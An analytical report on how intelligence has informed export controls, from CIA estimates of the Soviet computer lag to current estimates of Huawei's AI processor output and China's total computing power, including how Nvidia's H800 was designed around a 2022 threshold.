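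Many of the sources were open, including Soviet catalogues, technical journals, export brochures and reports of the computers on display at trade fairs in Leipzig and Budapest. An American firm had received a Soviet microprocessor in 1978, and experts had evaluated it. Analysts also used émigrés and secret informants, though the censor has deleted most of the details. Nobody had checked the published specifications of the newer Ryad mainframes on an actual machine, and the analysts thought them too optimistic.

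The delivery dates showed when a product first appeared but not how many units followed, a problem analysts now face with Chinese AI processors. The authors knew this and judged that including volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead, and about four in the case of mainframes. An American market research firm had estimated microprocessor shipments outside the communist world at over 60 million in 1983. The authors suspected that Soviet output was two to three orders of magnitude lower, or between 60,000 and 600,000, but admitted that their information was fragmentary.

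The analysts expected the gap to widen by one to three years by 1986. They expressed confidence mostly through their choice of verb ("we believe", "we estimate", "we suspect") and seldom gave odds. However, they did put the chance of a major Soviet breakthrough in a field such as optical computing at about even, which was a large qualification to the paper's subtitle, "Little Prospect for Catching Up".

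The estimate was weakest on military effect. The analysts had reliable reports that the Soviet armed forces were interested in microprocessors but could not name a weapon that contained a Soviet-made one. They could "speculate with reasonable confidence" that the lag had delayed or weakened systems that needed very fast computing, such as missile defence. For everything else, they said they lacked information. They also reported that Soviet engineers put three computers on each long-range missile to cope with unreliable parts. Individual computers had failed in flight tests, but the analysts knew of no test that had failed because of them.

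The paper gives nine main reasons for the Soviet lag, including central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas and poor customer support. Western export controls are not on the list. The paper does say that a complete Western factory or detailed production know-how could narrow a particular gap for a while, which clearly implies some value in denying them. But it does not estimate how many years of the lag the controls had caused.

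### What two outside panels found

Both National Academies panels saw intelligence evidence, including some highly classified material in 1991, and both supported a continued role for intelligence. Their criticisms are probably the closest thing to an independent review of this work.

The 1987 National Academies panel thought the evidence on the scale of Soviet collection was strong. It found the other evidence incomplete, and intelligence tended to arrive after officials had already gone a long way towards a decision. For this reason, the panel could not yet assess governments' changes to the controls over the previous few years. It thought that companies might be the best defence against diversion, because a business would notice when an unfamiliar customer made no commercial sense. Government agencies had mostly failed to tell companies that this information was valuable. The panel wanted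 better dialogue between researchers in industry, universities and government laboratories and the officials who decided what to control.

By 1991 the Soviet bloc was falling apart, and some intelligence sources may have been lost as a result. The second National Academies panel reported that diversion and legal purchases had become the main Soviet methods of acquiring technology, because so much of what the Soviets wanted was now dual-use. Even before CoCom freed most personal computers from control in 1990, the Soviets could legally buy those made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea. The panel felt it could draw no other valid conclusions about how Soviet practice was changing, because the evidence was anecdotal. It was even more worried about the lack of reliable information on countries seeking missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

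The panel gave the agencies particular credit for what it called "red side" analysis, which starts from what Soviet designers needed, given Soviet weapons and factories, rather than from what a Western army would have used a machine for. An analyst thinking of an American missile, with its single reliable computer, would have misjudged what the designers of the Soviet missile with three computers needed. The panel found that policy analysts often still assumed that the Soviets wanted machines for the same purposes as a Western army.

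It recommended that the agencies:

- produce reliable assessments of what the Soviets were now acquiring and how they used it, and share them with the other CoCom governments;
- expand their analysis of actual Soviet technical progress and of how technology spread within the bloc;
- get more resources, or move existing ones, to cover countries that might build weapons of mass destruction.

Both panels put the Soviet Union roughly five to ten years behind in most key technologies, which agrees fairly well with the 1985 estimate. This is weak confirmation, because the panels relied to some extent on the intelligence agencies' own judgments. Both drew on an annual Pentagon comparison of 20 technologies, in which the United States led in 13 in 1986 and 15 in 1990. An internal memorandum from the CIA (1986) describes this comparison as based on inputs from the agencies.

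### Did the intelligence help?

Gregory Allen directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), he writes that declassified CIA documents show intelligence agencies were "deeply involved" in helping to enforce export controls during the Cold War, and that they "delivered solid results by doing so". He thinks their capabilities for this work have since withered and that the government urgently needs to restore them.

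Noren's recollection seems less encouraging. He writes that the CIA was "consistently bearish" about Western embargoes because other countries would not join them and the Soviet bloc could adjust. Merton quotes the phrase as a judgment on export controls in general and adds that the CIA struggled to measure illicit transfer.

Allen and Noren may not disagree. Allen is discussing enforcement, meaning whether intelligence helped officials catch diverters and stop shipments. Noren's "bearish" refers to whether broad embargoes hurt the Soviet economy, and the examples that follow include grain and gas pipeline equipment. An agency could help customs officers seize a shipment of computers and still expect a grain embargo to fail. On measurement, Merton's reading also goes somewhat further than Noren's text. Noren used "not subject to measurement or easily denied" to describe the copying of Western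 designs, which can happen without smuggling.

Noren reports that analysts did try to measure how much the Soviets gained from Western technology in at least one sector. In a December 1986 paper on Soviet microelectronics, they estimated that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind in advanced integrated circuits and might have been 18 to 19 years behind without Western help. The estimate suggests that Western equipment saved the Soviets about a decade. Because most of the successful acquisitions were illicit, it also suggests that enforcement had let a great deal of equipment through. According to Merton, CIA analysts writing that year, apparently in the same paper, called export controls only "possibly" a factor in the remaining gap and mainly blamed Soviet management and production.

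Allen's claim needs independent evidence, because the commentary names no documents. The CIA's *Report of the SIG on the Transfer of Strategic Technology* (1983) offers some support. In it, an official told the deputy director that a senior policymaker had praised the committee's paper on China's high-technology trade cases. The same note reports praise for intelligence support to the review of the CoCom list as "key to progress". This shows that users of the intelligence were satisfied, but the account comes from inside the organisation being praised, and it concerns policy and control lists more than catching smugglers.

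The public record doesn't establish that intelligence produced "solid results" in enforcement, though it may have. Judging that would require knowing how many diversions intelligence helped to stop and how many got through. The first number isn't in these papers, and the second is probably unknowable. The 1987 National Academies panel had "no doubt" that many diversions escaped detection. In 1983 Swedish and West German authorities seized much of a consignment of seven advanced computers that a West German, Richard Mueller, had tried to divert through front companies. Some of the equipment still reached the Soviet Union, and the panel did not make clear whether intelligence agencies had tipped anyone off.

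That record is also a biased sample. The government chose which documents to release, and it published 859 of them to coincide with a CIA conference at Princeton in 2001 (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Releases Secret Cold War Documents About Soviets*, 2001). Noren's chapter in the conference volume, the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, draws largely on such papers. Some of the documents showed analysts overestimating Soviet power, so the selection was not simply flattering. The larger problem is probably the kind of paper that gets released. The agency can publish a long study of an industry after 20 years with a few deletions, but it may never release a two-line opinion on a licence or a tip from an informant in a front company. Such opinions and tips were a large part of the work, so the public record may make the agencies look less involved in individual cases than they were.

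Analysis did not always change the decision either. Noren recalls that in early 1982 CIA analysts told officials all over Washington that the Soviet Union could meet its commitments on a new gas pipeline to Western Europe without American compressors. About a third of the planned compressor power would move about two thirds of the gas. President Reagan still extended the sanctions on 18 June.

### How far the Soviet case applies to China

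Some of the Cold War difficulties have counterparts today. Officials still depend on allied governments that have their own exporters to consider, and still lose track of goods once they leave the first buyer. Galeev and Sastry also see a parallel in waste within the target country, comparing the Soviet scramble for the same computers with the inefficient stockpiling of AI processors by Chinese companies and local governments. They add that Beijing is trying to correct this by building a more unified national market, so analysts should not assume that the waste will last.

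The comparison breaks down over trade. The Soviet Union never developed computer companies that could compete abroad, and its machines rarely crossed even the borders within the Eastern bloc. China has large export markets and can retaliate with materials such as rare earths. It has also recruited specialists from leading foreign chip companies, whereas the Soviet Union had very little access to such people. Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom struggled even under nearly ideal conditions, so governments should probably expect less from controls now. (They also write that for all intents and purposes CoCom "worked", which is hard to square with this.)

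China's industrial base weakens the comparison further. CIA analysts could usually attribute the Soviet lag to the planned economy, and they expected foreign technology to spread slowly once it arrived. Merton thinks the United States may have managed with little measurement against such an inefficient opponent but cannot do so against China. If a company can absorb a new machine quickly, a small leak matters more, and an estimate that ignores leaks becomes inaccurate sooner.

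Even the Soviet planned economy could adapt in ways analysts did not expect. In March 1977 the CIA predicted that Soviet oil output would peak by the early 1980s at 550 to 600 million tons a year and then fall sharply. According to Noren, it reached 616 million tons in 1983 and, after a dip, 624 million in 1987. The analysts had correctly identified the industry's underlying problems, but they had underestimated its reserves and Moscow's willingness to move resources to Siberia in the middle of a five-year plan. Chinese officials and companies can probably redirect money at least as fast, so analysts could make the same mistake when forecasting how a control will affect them.

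The method used in 1985 to estimate how many years Soviet computers were behind American ones does not work well for Huawei's Ascend processors. It worked then because a Soviet computer usually had an American original with a known delivery date. Huawei designs its own processors, so an analyst estimating how many years they are behind has to choose whether to compare speed, memory, energy use or the number Huawei can make, and each may give a different answer.

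## Estimating chip production and computing power

An official assessing whether a chip control still matters will probably ask first how many AI processors Huawei can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 or fewer that year. Three months later a private research firm estimated 805,000 for the same year. Private analysts calculate such estimates by multiplying a few quantities, and they usually disagree about only one or two of those quantities.

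### The supply formula

A chip factory prints many copies of a design, called dies, on a round silicon wafer and cuts them apart. A packaging plant then mounts one or more working dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory to make a finished processor. People use "chip" for both the die and the processor, so a published chip count may refer to either.

Analysts calculate two limits on a year's output, and the smaller one sets the number of processors:

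- logic limit = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor × packaging yield
- memory limit = memory stacks available ÷ stacks per processor × packaging yield

This example uses invented numbers. A factory starts 10,000 wafers a month, or 120,000 a year, and each wafer holds 80 dies, for a total of 9.6 million. If the yield, the share of dies that work, is 30%, the factory gets 2.88 million working dies. Each processor needs two, and 90% of processors survive packaging, so the supply of logic dies limits output to about 1.3 million processors a year. The limit would be about 0.86 million with a yield of 20% and about 2.16 million with a yield of 50%.

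Now suppose there is only enough memory for 750,000 finished processors. Output is then 750,000 at all three yields, and the spare dies go into storage. Learning the true yield would not change an agency's estimate, but if the agency found that the memory stock was a third larger, its estimate would rise to a million at either of the higher yields. Better intelligence on memory is therefore more useful than better intelligence on yield, at least while memory is the scarcer part.

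Yield also depends on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates computing power around the world, gives an example in its September 2026 report on Huawei. If 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same arithmetic, about 18% of the dies for Huawei's Ascend 910C processor (about 665 square millimetres) would work, and about 35% of those for its successor, the Ascend 950 (about 400 square millimetres). Because more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce roughly 50 good Ascend 950 dies instead of 14 good 910C dies, though each would do less computation. Real yields will differ, partly because designers can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. But Huawei could more than triple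 its supply of good dies by changing a design, and satellite images would not show the change.

### Where the inputs come from

| Input | Usual evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | Toolmakers' shipments and filings, satellite images of factories | Managers decide how many wafers go to AI processors |
| Dies per wafer and per processor | Teardowns | They describe a design already on sale |
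| Yield and packaging yield | Secret reporting, inference from die size | Almost no public evidence |
| Memory | Filings by memory makers and distributors, teardowns | Stockpiles and smuggling |
| Imported processors | Sellers' filings, export licences | A licence is not a delivery |

Tool shipments show the most a factory could make. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. They thought SMIC gave a fairly small share of this capacity to Ascend dies because phone chips made better business sense. If SMIC gave all of it to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

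Taking a chip apart, known as a teardown, gives firmer answers but to narrower questions, such as who made the parts. TechInsights (2025), which sells teardowns to subscribers, finished its initial analyses of the 910C in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found dies made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea. An analyst who judged Chinese factories by the number of 910Cs would therefore have badly overestimated what they could make.

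Epoch used company filings to estimate how much memory smugglers brought into China. It looked at the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory that analysts suspect of involvement, treated revenue above the normal level as sales of smuggled memory, and divided that revenue by an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte. It also assumed that Huawei got 80% of the memory. Epoch calls the result "highly speculative" and says readers should treat it as a scenario.

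Secret reporting would help most in estimating yield, how wafers are divided between customers, and how much memory is left in warehouses. An intercepted production schedule might replace several of these guesses at once.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

Kessler told a House subcommittee on 12 June 2025 that Ascend "production capacity" for the year would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he was responding to lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground. He also warned them against a false sense of security.

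The main private estimates are much higher. One is from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Estimate | Processors in 2025 | Processors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | none given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 300,000 to 400,000 | none given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign memory |
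| McGuire's median case, December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire's high case, December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Part of the gap for 2025 may be a matter of definition. Kessler spoke of capacity, and if he meant what Chinese factories could make from start to finish, he would have left out processors built around TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies in breach of US controls, and they think its output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. Definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC itself to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B. They called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". McGuire, by contrast, suspects that SMIC made few or none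 of the dies in the 910B and 910C. In his published remarks, Kessler didn't say where BIS stood on this disagreement.

Private estimates have also been reported inconsistently. McGuire says that SemiAnalysis expected 200,000 to 300,000 finished processors in 2025, but the SemiAnalysis article gives 805,000 for that year and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. As a result, McGuire describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had already published roughly that figure. McGuire's main conclusion still holds, because even in the high case Huawei's 2025 production would provide only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

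Epoch's estimate of 800,000 for 2025 adds only limited support to the SemiAnalysis figure, because Epoch takes some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, including estimates of how many wafers ChangXin (CXMT) devotes to high-bandwidth memory.

The estimates for 2026 are more interesting, because two groups that agree about 2025 differ by a factor of five. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory. They thought that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 910Cs, while the supply of dies would have allowed more than five million. A year later, Epoch AI divided its 1.5 million processors by the source of their memory:

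- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory
- 430,000 910Cs, from the remaining foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 950DTs, with smuggled memory

The two groups nearly agree on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. They differ mostly because Huawei worked around the shortage with slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered and dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR to process the user's prompt, the stage of running a model that needs fast memory least. The memory limit in the formula was real, but it applied to one type of processor.

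Epoch's total is also less certain than it appears, because half of it comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Epoch notes that the total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations, but if both press reports are based on the company's plans, the match is partly circular.

When analysts subtract one large uncertain number from another, a modest mistake in either can halve the answer, as Epoch's stockpile estimate shows. Chinese firms had accumulated 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each by the end of 2024, and Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or about 166 million gigabytes. It subtracts about 122 million for the processors it thinks Huawei had already made, including memory lost in the one package in five that failed. The remaining 45 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, or 430,000 with smuggled memory. Without the smuggled memory,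 the remainder would be enough for only 150,000 if Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, and for 410,000 if it had received 90%.

### From processors to computing power

Processor counts are a poor measure of computing power because models differ so much. Analysts therefore convert the counts into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a processor's peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million processors in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equal to about 23 million H100s. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarise this as a gap of roughly 25 times.

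The measure leaves out memory and software. Software is a serious weakness for Huawei, whose engineers could not help DeepSeek complete a training run on Ascend processors. Counting memory, however, can make Huawei compare better with Nvidia. Epoch estimates that in 2028 Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia but 3.2% as much memory bandwidth, the speed at which processors can read memory.

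To get a national total, analysts have to add processors that China bought abroad, legally or not, and those it rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, does this:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled processors | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese processors | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
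| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate because Nvidia and AMD, the other large American designer of AI processors, are public companies whose filings show a good deal about sales to China. The smuggling figure is much less certain. ChinaTalk ran a simulation that drew values at random from plausible ranges, and its median for 2025 was 240,000 H100-equivalents. After news broke of a criminal case over an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia processors to China, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound, and the median rose 30% to 312,000.

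Rented computing is the largest component and the least certain, because it is located outside China and a rule could cut it off. BIS issued such a rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese AI developers from renting American processors in overseas data centres, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December.

A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from what China's AI models would need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after they had finished, so the agreement gives the estimate some support, but the ranges are so wide that the close match was partly luck. ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

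### Counting from satellite images: Horinger

Another approach is to start with a building. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They worked in five steps:

1. They identified and measured the cooling units in commercial satellite images and estimated how much heat the units could remove, which gives the electrical power the computers could use. They left out one zone with few cooling towers. The other four completed buildings could support 286 megawatts.
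2. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghosts in the image where fans were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
3. They reduced the capacity to match the reported share of server racks in use in the area, about 76%. That left 170 megawatts in operation.
4. They assumed that each building held the processors Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. This gave about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.
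5. They converted these into 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

This was about 7% of the computing power at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce Horinger's percentage to about 5.5%. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The projection assumes that a building now under construction takes about as long to complete as earlier ones and that Huawei fills it with 950DTs, the type that needs scarce memory.

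The first two steps resemble what military analysts do with missile silos, and they seem fairly sound. But for the fourth, Cottier and Bye couldn't see the processors through the roof, so they took the type from Epoch's own estimates of Huawei's sales. The site therefore can't serve as an independent check on those estimates. They did check that the site would have used a believable share of all 910Cs sold, about 11%, but a wide range of answers would have passed that test.

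### Rhodium's scenarios for 2027

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, asked how American policy might change the gap in computing power between the United States and China. It compared the total installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

In its enforcement scenario, Washington polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 processor, and the American lead in 2027 is 12-fold instead of sixfold. In its transactional scenario, Chinese companies can rent computing power from the large American cloud companies, and the American lead peaks at sevenfold in 2027.

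By 2030, Chinese chip production matters at least as much as the choice of policy. The lead is 17-fold under strict enforcement if Chinese production grows slowly, and 3-fold under the looser transactional policy if it grows quickly. It is 5-fold both under strict enforcement with fast growth and under the transactional policy with slow growth. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two policies is more likely than either in pure form.

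Rhodium presents these as scenarios rather than forecasts. Its headline results vary the growth of Chinese production separately from American policy. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but the results can't be used to determine whether strict enforcement would itself make Chinese production grow faster, which is what the two sides in Washington disagree about.

Rhodium's ratio of 6 is consistent with Epoch's 25 because the two measure different things. Epoch compares what two companies make in a year, while Rhodium compares everything each side can use, including Nvidia processors that Chinese firms have bought, smuggled or rented. An official who used the wrong ratio could easily think the lead was four times larger than it was.

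### Foreign availability today

The same estimates help officials judge foreign availability, which requires both a comparable product and enough supply for the target. A comparable product may exist even though the target can't get enough of it.

Whether China already had a match for Nvidia's H20 depends on how the chips are compared. Huawei's 910C is about five times as fast in raw arithmetic, but the H20 has fast memory and much better software, and according to ChinaTalk it may beat even the H100 at running trained models. Patel and colleagues consider the H20 and the 910C arguably comparable. By that standard, a Chinese alternative existed, but not in sufficient numbers. The H200 has no Chinese equivalent yet, and McGuire, working from Huawei's published plans, expects none before the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027.

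When the United States restricts a chipmaking tool, the alternative usually comes from an ally. To stack memory, for example, a factory has to etch deep vertical channels through the silicon. Epoch AI lists the American company Lam Research as subject to controls on tools for this step, but not Japan's Tokyo Electron. Patel and colleagues agree that the Chinese memory maker CXMT can still buy leading equipment for these channels from Japanese suppliers. They add that Japan and the Netherlands often adopt a matching rule six months after the United States, or never, and that Japanese toolmakers sell at higher margins while the rules differ.

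Sales figures can show when the target of export controls is adopting an alternative technology. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of machines that bond dies directly to one another. Huawei needs this kind of bonding to stack dies, which it plans to do in phone chips from 2026 and in Ascend processors from 2030. Chinese customers accounted for roughly 27% of Besi's revenue in early 2025 and 45% by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI, which calls this a noisy signal. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, unveiled its own bonding machine in March 2026. An analyst would want to know how many of these machines Naura had sold, and how well they worked, before telling BIS that a control on Besi's machines would come too late.

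### How both sides used the numbers on the H20 and H200

Supply estimates were part of the argument when BIS approved H20 sales in August 2025 and when President Trump announced in December that he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200. Refusing to sell American processors mainly gives Huawei the market if Huawei can make plenty of good ones. Otherwise, American processors fill a gap that China could not fill alone.

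McGuire made the second argument against the H200, saying that the decision to allow sales to China came partly from a belief, unsupported by the production estimates, that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told a House hearing in January 2026 that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, while the White House's top technology adviser defended them.

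Opponents of tighter controls rely more on a forecast than on current output. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, and others argued that tighter controls would only speed up China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American processors. A low output figure for 2025 doesn't refute this argument and may even support it, since a country short of processors has more reason to build factories. Patel and colleagues replied that China had been pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls and would not slow down whatever Washington sold it. In their view, the United States should offer a better processor only once China could ship large numbers of a processor competitive with an improved H20.

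Several participants also gained from high estimates of Huawei's strength, which Nvidia could use to argue for licences and Huawei could use to attract customers. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim from inside Huawei that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs.

It's hard to say how much the estimates affected the decisions. In December 2025 McGuire was still treating 200,000 as the US government's estimate for that year, and an official who accepted that figure would have had little reason to fear Huawei as a competitor. BIS may have revised the number privately, or officials may have cared more about later years. They may also have had reasons that did not depend on supply estimates. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had to resume sales to restart China's shipments of rare earths and magnets.

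An export licence is a poor measure of supply. BIS approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD processors to China between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records that a House committee released were marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million (Kommersant, *Министерство торговли США разрешило продать Китаю 879 тыс. ИИ-чипов Nvidia и AMD*, 2026). In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was also holding up the chips. It let in the first H200s case by case in August and required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

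An H200 is about as fast as an H100 in raw arithmetic, so 879,000 of them would provide roughly as much computing power as all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. An analyst who added the approved chips to Chinese production would have roughly doubled the estimate of new supply, and that estimate would have been wrong as of July.

### Why supply figures cannot show what a control caused

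Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If that is right, the controls may have worked very well, but Chinese companies might also have been far behind without them, because high-bandwidth memory is very hard to make.

Patel and colleagues come closest to estimating what would have happened without the controls. They estimate that Huawei would make about 300,000 processors in 2026, compared with more than five million if memory had been no obstacle, and conclude that the controls have been effective. But for the larger number they assume that Huawei could have bought all the memory it wanted and that all of SMIC's advanced dies would have gone into Ascends. For the smaller number they left out the slower memory that Huawei turned to. If Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million is more accurate, the controls reduced Huawei's output by less than Patel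 and colleagues thought, though many of the processors it did make are worse.

Timing also makes the effect of the controls harder to judge. In the month between the announcement of the memory controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline, Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues. That memory helped Huawei increase its output in 2025, so a comparison of the years before and after the rule would suggest that it had no effect or even helped Huawei. Some of the shortage in 2026 also comes from Beijing's reluctance to admit American processors rather than from American controls.

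In his Senate testimony, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen of CSIS (2025) argues that Chinese success in chips does not prove that export controls provoked it, because China also advanced rapidly in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no controls. Allen accepts that controls made Chinese leaders and companies want self-reliance more. The memory maker YMTC, however, put more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work on removing American technology in 2019, before any significant control applied to it. Wanting self-reliance does not guarantee achieving it, and Allen thinks controls have both helped and hindered Chinese firms at different times.

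Other CSIS researchers are more pessimistic about controls. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a brief setback followed by an all-out national effort that has already produced "startling achievements", including Huawei's recovery after 2019. Its examples show that Chinese companies made progress under controls, but not that they progressed faster than they would have without them. Allen warns against confusing the two.

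Allen also cites a study by Bernstein, an equity research firm, that compared parts of the chip industry. Bernstein found that the difficulty of each part's technology and market predicted China's progress better than the extent of American controls did. Allen uses this finding against the claim that controls speed up China's progress, but it counts about equally against the claim that controls, rather than difficulty, hold China back.

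The best available test is probably for analysts to forecast what will happen with and without a rule before it takes effect, then compare the forecasts with events. If any agency made such forecasts for the chip rules, it hasn't published them.

### What private figures hide

Nearly all the numbers in this debate come from private groups, because the government's are either classified or given only as a single figure in testimony. These groups publish far more of their reasoning than Kessler did. Epoch and ChinaTalk also publish their models, so a reader can change an assumption and see how the result changes.

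Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies know more than private analysts. The CIA may know SMIC's actual yields and consider the private estimates naive, or it may rely on SemiAnalysis too. ChinaTalk hopes the government has a credible secret estimate but doesn't know whether it does. Agreement among the private estimates may not mean they are accurate. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei numbers from Epoch, and Epoch takes some of its memory data from SemiAnalysis, so one error could appear in all three.

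Publication can also eliminate a source of evidence. Patel and colleagues exposed one channel for smuggled memory and believe it then closed, because the distributors' revenue returned to normal. That may have helped enforcement, but anyone using the revenue to measure smuggling could no longer do so. An intelligence agency might have kept the finding secret and continued to monitor the channel.

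American companies hold some of the missing facts. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

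## Cases in which officials were surprised

If an agency's estimate of Huawei's output is wrong, the mistake can sit in a classified file for years. A new product is much harder to miss. Since 2022, American officials seem to have been caught out by a processor from Nvidia, a phone from Huawei and two language models from DeepSeek. People tend to call such episodes intelligence failures, but at least four different failures can leave an official surprised:

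- **Not collecting.** Nobody in government had the information.
- **Not understanding.** Somebody had it but didn't see what it meant.
- **Not being heard.** An analyst saw what it meant, but the warning didn't reach or persuade the people writing the rule.
- **Knowing but not acting.** Officials accepted the warning and then moved too late, or decided not to move.

More informants would help only with the first problem, and engineers and business analysts would help with the second. The other two are problems of procedure and politics.

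### The 2022 threshold and Nvidia's H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding both directions together, and that scored at least 4,800 for arithmetic. The score is the number of bits in each operation multiplied by trillions of operations per second, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. Exporters were to take both figures from the highest value the maker claimed in a manual or brochure.

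The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that failed to meet one of them. Nvidia slowed the link between chips without reducing their arithmetic performance. Link speed was the only difference between the A800 and the A100, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023). Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* gives the H800's link speed as around 300 gigabytes a second, while the Congressional Research Service gives 400. Nvidia declined to disclose the exact differences between the H800 and the H100.

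The link matters because engineers split the training of a large model among many chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. A slower link may reduce performance only modestly, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gimps H100 Hopper GPU to sell as H800 to China* expected a considerable loss. For example, if the chips spend 80% of their time calculating and 20% waiting for data, cutting the link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second makes the waiting 50% longer, so a 100-hour job takes 110 hours. Engineers can reduce this loss by having chips send data while they calculate.

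It isn't clear how large the penalty was for using H800s instead of H100s. When BIS revised the rule, it said that additional chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. Allen cites DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. Allen takes this as the H800's penalty, which would be hard to reconcile with BIS's description. But Liang may have been counting other handicaps too, and he had a reason to stress the shortage.

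Nvidia was the best-informed party. It had warned investors in September 2022 about the threat to its exports, and it said that the A800 "went into production in Q3", according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Production began either before the rule came out or within a few weeks of it, depending on whether Nvidia meant the calendar year or its financial year. Foreign intelligence agencies were badly placed to discover this because Nvidia is an American company. BIS could have asked Nvidia what it would build if the threshold were set at 600. It did consult its technical advisory committees, but it was in a hurry, and the published record doesn't show whether that question came up.

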